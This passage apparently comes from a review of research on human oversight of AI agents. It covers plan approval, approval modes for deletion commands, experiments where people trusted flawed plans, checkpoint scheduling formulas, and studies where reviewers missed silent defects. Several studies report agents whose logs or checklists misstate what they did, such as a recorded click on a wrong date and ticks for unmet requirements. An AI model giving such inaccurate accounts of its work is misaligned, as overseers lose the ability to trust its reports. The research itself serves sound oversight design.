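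This test is strict, because one missed step fails the run, and it is also noisy. The researchers used a program to judge whether each run had followed its plan, then compared its judgments with those of two people on 100 runs. The program's agreement with the two people was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two people agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.35. Since they often disagreed about whether the agent had followed its plan, a user may not be able to tell either.

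Both studies used small or older models, and the leading agents of late 2026 may keep to their plans better. Neither study tested whether people who had read a plan could predict the agent's next action. The results suggest that readers would usually be right to expect Devstral-small to go through the phases of finding, reproducing, fixing and checking, but usually wrong to expect every step of a seven-step household plan to happen in order.

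The Magentic-UI study did not test whether seeing a plan helps users predict what the agent will do, although this was one of the benefits the system's designers hoped for. In a direct test, researchers would show the plan to half of the participants, pause the agent at random points and ask all participants what it will do next. The test would also have to include runs in which the agent departs from the plan, because participants who trust the plan might predict those runs worse than participants who never saw it.

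### One approved step, three commands

An agent can follow every step of a plan and still do damage. Suppose the plan for the password-reset page ends with "Remove temporary files left by the tests." The developer approves it, having no reason to keep temporary files. The tests have left `test-output.tmp` in the project folder, but they have also written results to a `results` folder that already held the only copy of last month's measurements. If the agent deletes that whole folder, the measurements are lost.

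The agent could carry out the step with any of the commands in the table. The option the developer chose when approving the plan determines what happens next.

| Command | What it deletes | Manually approve edits | Auto-accept edits | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rm test-output.tmp` | The temporary file | Asks | Runs | The reviewer decides and should allow it |
| `rm -r results` | The test results and last month's measurements | Asks | Runs | The reviewer should block it if it realises that the measurements are older than the session |
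| `git clean -fd` | Every file that Git neither tracks nor ignores, including new work the developer has not yet added | Asks | Asks | The reviewer blocks it by default |

The plan doesn't change any of these outcomes. With edits accepted automatically, the harmless deletion and the one that destroys the measurements both run without a prompt, because Claude Code allows `rm` inside the project folder. With manual approval, the developer sees the command but may mistake `rm -r results` for the removal of temporary files they already approved. Auto mode protects best against `git clean -fd`, but its protection of `results` depends on whether the reviewer has information about the folder's contents.

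The step gave a purpose but left the agent to choose which files to delete. "Delete `test-output.tmp` and nothing else" would have given the developer a specific action to check. But the agent wrote the plan before the tests ran, so it may not have known which files they would leave. It could have promised to list the files before deleting them, but a written promise would not by itself have made it do so.

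### Turning a plan into a limit

A program can make an agent follow the order of a plan by handing it one step at a time. Oota and colleagues tested several versions of this. On household tasks, one model completed 48% of tasks with its plan as text and 56% when the program enforced a fixed plan. It completed 63% when it could revise the remaining steps after each result, and 84% when a coordinator divided the task into smaller goals. On coding tasks, a fixed plan raised the same model's score only from 36% to 37%. Agents therefore seem to benefit more from a suitable way of organising the work than from being held to a fixed plan.

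Enforcing the order of steps does not limit what the agent does within each step. A program that makes the agent finish the tests before it cleans up would still let it delete the wrong folder. To prevent that, the approved plan would have to set permissions. If it named three files, for example, the program could let the agent edit those three and ask the user about any others. Continue already removes some of an agent's tools during planning, and a product could do the same afterwards to keep the agent within the approved plan.

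The limit causes difficulty because plans are incomplete. An agent may discover halfway through that the reset page needs a change to a fourth file, and it would have to stop until the user answered a prompt. But the prompt would appear only when the agent was about to go beyond what the user had agreed to, which gives the user a reason to read it. The better the agent had investigated before writing the plan, the less often the prompt would appear.

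Magentic-UI partly does this by asking for approval again when it replans. However, its coordinating agent decides whether a new plan is necessary, so undetected drift from the plan will not trigger a request. Magentic-UI therefore also checks actions separately, whatever the plan contains. Its developers labelled each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always requires approval and scrolling never does, while a model decides whether a particular click needs it.

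Participants in the study wanted approvals for payments and emails, but six of the 12 saw no need for one before the agent added an item to a shopping cart. Three also found it excessive to have to approve a revised plan after requesting the change themselves. Three participants, including one of those three, wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see. A program could address both complaints by accepting the user's own edits immediately and highlighting only the agent's changes.

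## The Plan-Then-Execute experiment on flawed plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes an experiment in which 248 people received an AI agent's plans for everyday errands. Half of the plans were flawed. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan, then compared their answers with the plan's quality and with what the agent did. Some participants could correct the plan before the agent carried it out, and some could correct each action as the agent proposed it.

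### Six errands

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, and used simulated services, so no real money moved. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only if it covered the whole request and included every necessary detail. Three of the six starting plans scored below 5.

| Task | Score of starting plan | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 US dollars | 2 | Puts two transactions in one step |
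| Pay off a credit card and check its next bill | 3 | Never looks up the full card number from the last five digits |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | Ends with a step that matches none of the agent's tools |
| Set weekday alarms and change Thursday's | 5 | None |
| Book flights from London to Amsterdam and back | 5 | None |
| Plan a week in Japan and book hotels | 5 | None |

Participants did all six tasks in random order. About half could edit the plan, and the others had to use it as it was. Within each half, some supervised the agent step by step and the rest let it run automatically, making four groups of 60 to 64 people.

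### Editing a plan and overriding an action

Each plan was a numbered list with up to three levels. In shortened form, the currency plan read:

1. Log in to the account
2. Conduct foreign exchange transactions
   - 2.1 Buy euros
   - 2.2 Sell US dollars

The software turned each main step into exactly one action, so the agent logged in, bought the euros and finished without selling any dollars. A tutorial explained the one-action rule to participants.

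People editing the plan could open a list of the actions available to the agent, and could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Splitting step 2 at "Sell US dollars" would have fixed the currency plan.

Supervisors saw each proposed action on a card, with details such as the account and the amount. "Proceed" ran it, "Feedback" let them ask for a different proposal, and "Specify Action" let them choose an action from a list and fill in the details themselves. After the action ran, they could accept the result or ask the agent to try again.

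They could not go back and change the plan, so a supervisor who noticed the missing dollar sale could no longer add a step for it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that oversight requires real alternatives, such as changing the plan, pausing the agent and restoring a safe state. This experiment offered only some of these, each at a fixed stage.

Most participants used the controls they had. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Of the 124 supervisors, 114 changed at least one action rather than clicking "Proceed" throughout. In total, supervisors specified an action themselves 445 times and gave the agent feedback 254 times.

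### Calibrated trust, worked for two plans

At the planning stage, participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues turned each answer into a score for calibrated trust:

- 1 if the person trusted a plan that scored 5, or distrusted one that scored less
- 0 otherwise

The alarm plan scored 5, so participants got 1 point for answering yes and 0 for answering no. In the group that could neither edit nor supervise, 94% answered yes, for an average of 0.94. The currency plan scored 2, so participants got 1 point only for answering no. Seven of the 63 people in the same group answered no, for an average of 0.11.

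For people who could edit, the score depended on their final plan. Someone who repaired the currency plan and then trusted it scored 1, while someone who damaged the alarm plan and trusted the result scored 0.

| Task | Calibrated trust, fixed plan | Calibrated trust, editable plan | Quality, fixed plan | Quality, editable plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.11–0.20 | 0.13–0.27 | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 |
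| Credit card | 0.11–0.21 | 0.17–0.20 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| TV repair | 0.03–0.10 | 0.07–0.10 | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 |
| Alarms | 0.94–0.97 | 0.80–0.90 | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 |
| Flights | 0.84–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 |
| Japan trip | 0.81 | 0.75–0.85 | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 |

Calibrated trust was between 0.75 and 0.97 on tasks that started with a good plan, and between 0.03 and 0.27 on tasks that started with a flawed one. Each range covers two groups, one with automatic execution and one with supervised execution. Editing did not reliably improve calibrated trust on any task, and reduced it on the alarm task.

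Averaged over the tasks, the two groups with fixed plans trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the good ones, so their answers were almost no help in telling which plans had flaws. The groups averaged 0.51 and 0.50, and someone who said yes to all six fixed plans would average 0.50. The high scores therefore don't show that people were good at recognising sound plans. Being asked gave them little protection, as with the pilots who missed conflicts in the clearances they accepted.

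Plan-Then-Execute (He et al.) reports a correlation of 0.72 between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, and concludes that people calibrate their trust better when the plan is good. But the same pattern would appear if everyone trusted every plan, and the correlation between quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

The measure is also weak because participants were asked about the outcome but scored on the quality of the plan. In the group that could neither edit nor supervise, the 79% who trusted the flawed credit card plan were scored as mistaken, even though the agent produced a correct result for 78% of the group. The 81% who trusted the sound plan for the Japan trip were scored as showing good judgement, but only 6% of the group got a correct result.

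People would still score poorly if their trust in the plan were judged by the outcome. In that group, the share who trusted the plan varied only from 79% to 94% across the six tasks, while the share of correct results varied from 0% to 98%.

### What editing did to the plans

People who could edit produced slightly worse plans on average, scoring 3.6 to 3.7 compared with 3.8 for the original plans. The three good plans already had the top score, and all three got worse, as did the TV repair plan. The credit card plan hardly changed, and only the currency plan improved.

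Repairing the flawed plans meant splitting a step in the currency plan, adding one to the credit card plan and deleting one from the TV plan. Across all the tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. That is more than one split for each person who could edit, enough for all of them to repair the currency plan, but only 10% to 13% of them completed both transactions. Many must have made their changes in the wrong places.

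Some of the damage was probably accidental, since deleting a step also removed everything under it, and participants asked for an undo button. The figures may understate the harm because He and colleagues excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

Still, nobody completed the currency task without editing the plan, even when they supervised every action. On the alarm task, however, the plan already worked, and editing it reduced correct results from 89–95% to 75–82%.

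One participant found planning difficult and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", then realised that a couple needed another look. The participant wanted to test a plan, see what happened and revise it. In ordinary use, Claude Code users send back 39% of their plans, but participants in this experiment had no button for rejecting a plan outright.

### The wrong route through Japan

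The travel request named seven sights, required a visit to the Nara deer park on 4 October and limited hotels to 10,000 yen a night. The plan was to prepare several itineraries, ask the user to choose one and book the hotels. It deserved its score of 5, but during automatic execution the agent usually chose the itinerary itself and picked "route-1", which did not fit the request, instead of the correct "route-2". This mistake then affected the hotel bookings.

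Nobody could have found this error by reading the plan, because the itineraries didn't exist yet. A supervisor saw the agent's proposed choice on a card and could correct it before the agent went ahead. Supervision raised the share of correct results from 3–6% to 22–23%.

| Task | Neither | Supervising only | Editing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
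| TV repair | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Japan trip | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The Japan trip was the only task on which supervision reliably increased correct results. With a fixed plan, small declines on four other tasks cancelled out the gain, although those declines could be due to chance. Even on the Japan task, most supervisors didn't get a correct trip. "Plan-Then-Execute" notes that some didn't notice that the route conflicted with the request. Noticing this required comparing the card with a long list of sights and dates.

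The last step of the TV repair plan looked harmless: send the user the reservation number. But the agent had no tool for that, and in the run that He and colleagues reproduce, it submitted the repair request a second time. A user supervising the execution could see this duplicate booking, which was not apparent from the plan.

About a third of the 717 runs with a top-scoring plan still produced the wrong result. The agent used the wrong details, such as the wrong route, in 48.9% of these failures and did not produce a valid action in another 48.5%. It chose the wrong kind of action in only 2.6%. This is consistent with the idea that a plan predicts an agent's choice of tools better than the details of its actions, at least for this agent.

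Some participants became more suspicious once they could judge the execution. Among those who could neither edit the plan nor supervise its execution, 11% had distrusted the currency plan, but 48% distrusted its execution, which always left out the dollar sale. About half still trusted it. Supervising did not reliably improve calibrated trust in the execution on any task.

A later study, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), found a similar gap between checking for errors and finding them. Its 36 participants oversaw agents that did most of the work. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied greatly.

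### Workload and confidence

The Plan-Then-Execute study measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task feels. Being able to edit plans made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating. Supervising affected how much effort people reported and how well they thought they had done. The researchers had expected the study to take 30 minutes, and they paid for an extra ten when participants both edited plans and supervised.

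The people who could neither edit nor supervise were the most confident in both the plan and its execution. Editing reduced confidence in the plan, and supervising reduced confidence in the execution. Calibrated trust did not improve, though the lower confidence might have been useful if people had doubted the flawed plans in particular.

People with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, but their trust in its execution was slightly less well calibrated. They did not complete more tasks correctly than people with less experience.

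Given the work involved, it makes sense to ask people for help only where they can add something. He and colleagues suggest showing the expected action beside each step of a plan. For the currency plan, this would have shown a purchase of euros but no sale of dollars. They also suggest a simulated trial run before the real one, which could also have revealed the wrong route through Japan.

### What counted as a flaw

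Two of the three flawed plans failed mainly because of how the software worked. The currency plan was to buy euros and sell dollars, as the user had asked, but the software allowed only one action per main step. The TV plan failed because its last line had no matching tool. To spot these flaws, people had to remember a rule from the tutorial or compare the plan with the list of tools. The results are strong evidence that people cannot tell from a sensible-looking plan whether an agent can carry it out, but weaker evidence about plans in which the agent has misunderstood the user.

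The flaw in the credit card plan is closer to an ordinary omission. According to the paper's appendix, the agent cannot carry out the task correctly without the full card number, yet automatic execution succeeded 78% of the time. A participant who trusted that plan may therefore have had good reason to.

All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, so the experiment can't separate the effect of risk from that of the flaw. The higher risk probably doesn't explain the misplaced trust, because people tended to trust a plan less when they saw more risk in the task.

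The participants were crowd workers doing errands that weren't their own. The flight request, for example, mentioned a meeting "next Wednesday" but asked for flights there and back "tomorrow". A real traveller would probably query the dates, but a participant couldn't know which was right, and the plan earned full marks for following the instruction. The bonus for a good plan or a correct result was only five pence. However, the analysis excluded nearly 100 of the 347 people recruited, mostly because they had failed an attention check, so those who remained may have been more attentive than average.

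A newer agent would change many of the success rates. It should produce a valid action more often, and most current agents can take several actions to complete one step, which removes the flaw in the currency plan. But people may not judge its plans any better. A stronger model may write plans with fewer flaws, but those that remain could be just as hard to see.

### Newer plans and newer agents

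Nobody appears to have published a direct replication with a newer agent. The closest follow-up on plans is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three plans contained a deliberate error, either a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, including any error.

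These errors concerned the work itself, so participants did not need to know a special format to find them. They still gave less accurate feedback on the flawed plans than on the sound ones, even when they could see the finished draft. This makes it harder to attribute the earlier result to GPT-3.5 or the one-action rule alone.

The researchers also tested questions that people had to answer before giving their verdict. One group was asked what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. A second was asked which step mattered most and what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group got both kinds of question, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

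In the simple comparison, people who considered assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered what-if questions, but not reliably fewer than those who got no questions. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, so their preferences did not match their performance.

The paper's other analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, contradicts this. In that analysis, people who considered assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people who were given no questions, and flawed plans were easier to judge than sound ones. Since both patterns are reversed, accuracy may have been coded the wrong way round, but the paper does not discuss this. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study offers little support for adding such questions to a plan preview.

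Another follow-up, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested four ways of supervising agents on real websites with 48 participants. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies that involved a plan, but these strategies did not help people as much in stopping a problematic action once it was visible. A plan may therefore be useful because it guides the agent, even if the person reading it catches few mistakes. Whether people intervened also depended on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed their judgement, which most supervisors of the Japan trip evidently could not.

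Better editing tools might avoid some of the damage that He and colleagues saw. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a prototype that lets people edit a plan's structure directly or describe the change to a language model, for one part of the plan or all of it. In a study at an industrial research laboratory, 13 participants combined these methods and weighed effort against control and risk. They used language models daily and said they habitually checked the output, so they were very different from the crowd workers. There were also too few of them to show whether such tools repair more plans than they harm.

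*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* provides evidence for involving users during execution. It tested Pista, an agent that lets users intervene at each step. Sixteen people used both Pista and an ordinary spreadsheet agent. With Pista, they found errors that, according to the researchers, a review of the finished spreadsheet would not have revealed. They also understood the task differently and felt that the result was partly their own work.

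*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building secure agents, draws on the experiment by He and colleagues to recommend automatic planning with user-involved execution for many critical systems. In the experiment, that combination produced correct results 53% of the time, compared with 54% when people were involved in neither stage and 56% when they were involved in both. Supervision clearly helped only when the agent had to choose between options it had found along the way, and someone who supervised every step of the currency task still could not complete it. For the highest risks, the guide adds expert approval of the plan before any execution. That may be wise, but the experiment did not test experts, and its participants trusted flawed plans as much as good ones.

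## How often to stop for a check during a task

A plan review comes before the agent has made most of its mistakes, and supervising every action can take as long as doing the task by hand. An agent could instead work for several steps between checks. Stopping too often keeps the person answering requests for the whole task, but if the agent stops too rarely, an early mistake can spoil everything that follows and force it to repeat the work. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a scheduling problem and calculate where to put the checks so that the task reaches a correct result in the least time.

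### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

To see how people look for mistakes, Zhou and colleagues watched eight participants use three agents for everyday tasks, such as booking a hotel or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants followed the same cycle:

1. They confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they had asked for.
2. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going back to the start and reading forward until they found the first bad step.
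3. They corrected the agent by telling it what it should have done.
4. They waited while the agent redid the work from that step.

Participants reached the diagnosis stage in 35 of 40 attempts and the correction stage in 33. The agents' most common error was a mismatch between their log and their actions. In one travel task the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July, so someone who read only the log would have missed the error.

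Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One agent let people take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

### From one decision to a sequence

Long before today's agents, researchers were calculating when software should involve a person. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the details.

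Horvitz compares the value of acting and not acting, both when the user wants the action and when they don't. If B is what the user gains from a wanted action and L is what they lose from an unwanted one, acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that they want it is above

L / (L + B)

If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the program should be more than 90% sure the user wants the action before taking it.

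This method covers one decision at a time. In a 12-step task, a mistake at step 2 may also ruin steps 3 to 12, so the value of a check depends on how much work the agent has done since the last one. Zhou and colleagues extend the idea to a whole sequence, using five quantities:

- the probability that the agent gets each step right
- the time a person needs to confirm the work so far
- the time to inspect one step while looking for an error
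- the time to explain the correction
- the time the agent needs to redo a step

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. In simplified notation, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = C + P₀ × R(j) + Σ Pₘ × (D + E + A + R(m − 1))

C is the time to confirm the work at step j. P₀ is the probability that every step since the last check is right, and R(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end. The sum covers each step m where the first error could have happened, and Pₘ is the probability that it happened there. For each m, D is the time to inspect the steps up to m, E the time to explain the correction, and A the time to redo steps m to j. The user has then verified the work up to step m − 1 and continues from there. The formula omits the time for the agent's first pass through the steps, which is the same under any schedule.

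For example, if an agent stops for a check after three steps, and each step has a 90% chance of being right, there is a 72.9% chance that all three are right. The chance that the first error is in step 1 is 10%, compared with 9% for step 2 and 8.1% for step 3. An error in step 1 takes one inspection to find but makes the agent redo all three steps, while a first error in step 3 takes three inspections to find but makes the agent redo only that step.

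A program then works backwards from the final step, which always has a check, and finds the best place for the next check from each earlier point. In simulations of a 16-step task, it scheduled checks at almost every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of its steps right, and only at the end when the agent got 99% right. It put more checks among four middle steps when they were less reliable than the rest. It spaced checks further apart when confirming took longer, and when errors were quick to find and redo, because finding them late did less damage.

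### A simpler calculation

A simplified version, which is only an illustration and not the model by Zhou and colleagues, makes the trade-off easier to see. Suppose each step takes time t and goes wrong with probability p. A check that takes time c follows every k steps, and if it finds any error, the agent redoes that whole stretch. One attempt at a stretch takes kt + c and succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected time per stretch is

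(kt + c) / (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this to a task of 20 steps, with 30 seconds per step and 20 seconds per check.

| Steps between checks | Expected time if 5% of steps go wrong | Expected time if 0.5% go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,053 s | 1,005 s |
| 2 | 886 s | 808 s |
| 4 | 859 s | 714 s |
| 5 | 879 s | 697 s |
| 10 | 1,069 s | 673 s |
| 20 (only at the end) | 1,729 s | 685 s |

The less reliable agent finishes the task in half the time when it stops for a check every four steps instead of only at the end. For the more reliable agent, a check every ten steps is best, but checking only at the end takes only 12 seconds longer. When errors are rare, the best interval is roughly the square root of c / (tp), so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors should stop about a third as often.

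Avoiding very short and very long intervals between checks matters more than choosing the exact interval. With the less reliable agent, the task takes at most about 3% longer than the shortest time if checks come every two to five steps. A designer who knows only roughly how often the agent fails can therefore still choose a reasonable schedule.

### Testing the schedule on 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. They used a simulated agent, which let them control its mistakes and working time. Participants supervised it in three kinds of task, with checks at the calculated points in some trials and only at the end in others.

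| Task | Steps | Assumed chance that a step is right | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 17.4% |
| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 7.5% |
| Overcooked, a cooking game | 16 | 93% | 15.6% |

Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds. People spent more time confirming, but they and the agent saved even more time on diagnosis and repeated work. Each confirmation was 38% quicker because people only had to think about the latest steps. In a survey afterwards, 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred a single check at the end.

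Intermediate checks reduced the time taken by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and by 2% when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because most of the checks had only confirmed correct work.

These savings are relative to checking only at the end. Zhou and colleagues tested checking every step only in a simulation, not with participants. In the simulation, tasks took longest with very few checks or very many. The calculated schedule was only slightly faster than the best random schedule with the same number of checks. When the steps are similar, the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact positions.

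The experiment also favoured intermediate checks because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The reported saving appears to come from those six alone. At the accuracy rates in the table, about a third of runs would contain no error, and extra checks can only add time to those runs. The saving would be smaller still with a more reliable agent.

Participants also supervised one agent at a time and had nothing else to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks some information, which it can search for or request while it continues with other parts of its task. They found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking early, because the person may answer before the agent needs the information. But the best question to answer first depends on all the questions waiting, not just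 on each agent's own situation. In 864 artificial cases, a method that took this into account reduced costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, just as Zhou and colleagues assume that a person who checks the work can tell whether it is right.

### Mistakes that nobody can redo

Both the formula and the simpler calculation measure a mistake only by the time it takes to repair. Suppose the agent booking the Lisbon trip pays for the wrong non-refundable room at step 7, and the traveller notices at the next check, after step 8. The calculation adds a minute or two for redoing the work but leaves out the lost €250.

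In the model by Zhou and colleagues, a check always inspects steps that the agent has already taken, so even a check after every step would come too late to stop the payment. Stopping it would require a confirmation prompt beforehand, like the ones browser agents show.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some errors lose money, reach the wrong person or cannot be undone. They suggest counting these harms as well as the time needed to redo a step, and requiring a check for high-stakes actions however reliable the agent seems. Participants also wanted more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and were content with one at the end for groceries. But the agents often failed at shopping, so a schedule based on error rates interrupted people more often than they expected on a task they considered trivial.

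Horvitz's method can already include money, because L can stand for any loss. If one payment in 100 is wrong and each wrong payment loses the traveller €250, a confirmation prompt saves €2.50 on average if the traveller always catches the error, which is probably worth 20 seconds of their time. If they notice errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers noticed dangerous commands, the prompt saves 34 cents on average.

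Asking the agent itself a question at the last moment can also change what it does. *SEAM* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped computer-using agents on the page where the next click would complete a booking and asked them whether to submit it. This reduced harmful bookings by 5–12 percentage points and legitimate ones by less than three. Such a question takes none of the user's time, but the agents still made many harmful bookings, so it could supplement a prompt to the user but not replace it.

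### Looking at the work and missing the error

A check saves time only if the person finds the error. Zhou and colleagues report completion times and preferences from their main experiment, but not how often participants found the errors. The eight people they watched earlier failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 attempts. In some of these, they noticed that the result was wrong but could not find the step that caused it.

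In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Magentic-UI logs its agents' actions, with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

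In the second study, people looked at finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers summarised the agent's work in three ways, each with links to screenshots.

| Summary | Share of wrong answers that people spotted |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Short text explaining the answer, with citations | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% |

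Each summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations are consistent with the result: when they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the aquarium's website and compared two prices without showing that it guessed one of them. The Plan-Then-Execute participants had a similar problem when they judged plans whose steps all sounded sensible.

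In the third study, the researchers added the checklist and assumptions to the full log and compared this new display with the ordinary log. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log. The detailed results imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The difference came from two correct answers that people using the ordinary log had rejected.

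People who caught an error did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 with the ordinary log. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside requirements contributed, since a requirement got a tick whenever the agent's log listed it as met, even if it wasn't.

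The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Participants knew their job was to judge the answers, half of which were wrong, and they could use a browser to do the task themselves. Several said they would not make that much effort in everyday life, so a catch rate of about half may be better than most people would manage at a routine checkpoint.

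### Defects that pass the tests

*Looks Fine to Me* shows where such checks fail. Each participant completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of them, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the tests that participants had to run before submitting their work.

One task was to add up gym members' charges. The defective code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example would not, and neither would asking the agent in general terms to check its work.

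The researchers traced how far participants got in the 71 tasks with a silent defect and a recorded outcome.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total fixed to 28 (39%). The largest drop came between the first two stages, when people checked the code without working out what could be wrong with it. In five tasks, they saw evidence that revealed the defect but misread it. In 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect, they rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

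This lack of scrutiny would be hard for an interface to detect from the person's behaviour. Participants wore gaze-tracking glasses, but their eye movements did not reliably distinguish the tasks in which they resolved the defect from those in which they missed it. Time was a better indicator, as participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. However, the longer time includes fixing the defect, so it does not show that making people wait would help them find more.

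A recent failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. In another task, the agent's code visibly failed the tests. When a silent defect came immediately afterwards, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds, scheduled checks on a reliable agent would be less effective, because most of them will follow a stretch of correct work. The drop in the catch rate during Claude Code sessions fits this pattern.

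### What more frequent checks can fix

The simpler calculation can also account for a person who misses some errors. For the agent that gets 5% of its steps wrong, we can assume that each check catches 39% of faulty stretches, which is the share of silent defects that participants resolved.

| Steps between checks | Expected time | Chance that the finished task is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,020 s | 53% |
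| 4 | 755 s | 52% |
| 20 (only at the end) | 830 s | 48% |

When a reviewer misses some errors, checking every step barely improves the result over checking only at the end, because each mistake is still reviewed only once. With a check every four steps, the task takes 859 seconds with a perfect reviewer and less time with a careless one, because unnoticed errors cause no rework. A company that measured only completion time would therefore count careless checking as an improvement.

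The calculation assumes that people check 20 steps at once as well as they check one. Short stretches may be easier to check, which would favour frequent stops, but frequent stops may cause approval fatigue. An experiment that varied the interval and measured the catch rate would settle the matter, but no study described here did this.

Some systems stop when there are signs of trouble instead of at fixed intervals. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) describes an assistant that pauses another agent after repeated tool failures, when progress stalls or before a risky, irreversible action. This avoids many needless checks, but the agent would not stop for a defect that produces none of these signs.

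At a scheduled check, the interface could help people decide what to look for. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests showing what the passing tests establish and which requirements they leave untested. For the gym charges, the agent might stop with the note "All tests pass. None of them includes a refund." The reader would then know which test to run next, though nobody has yet measured how many more defects people find with such notes.
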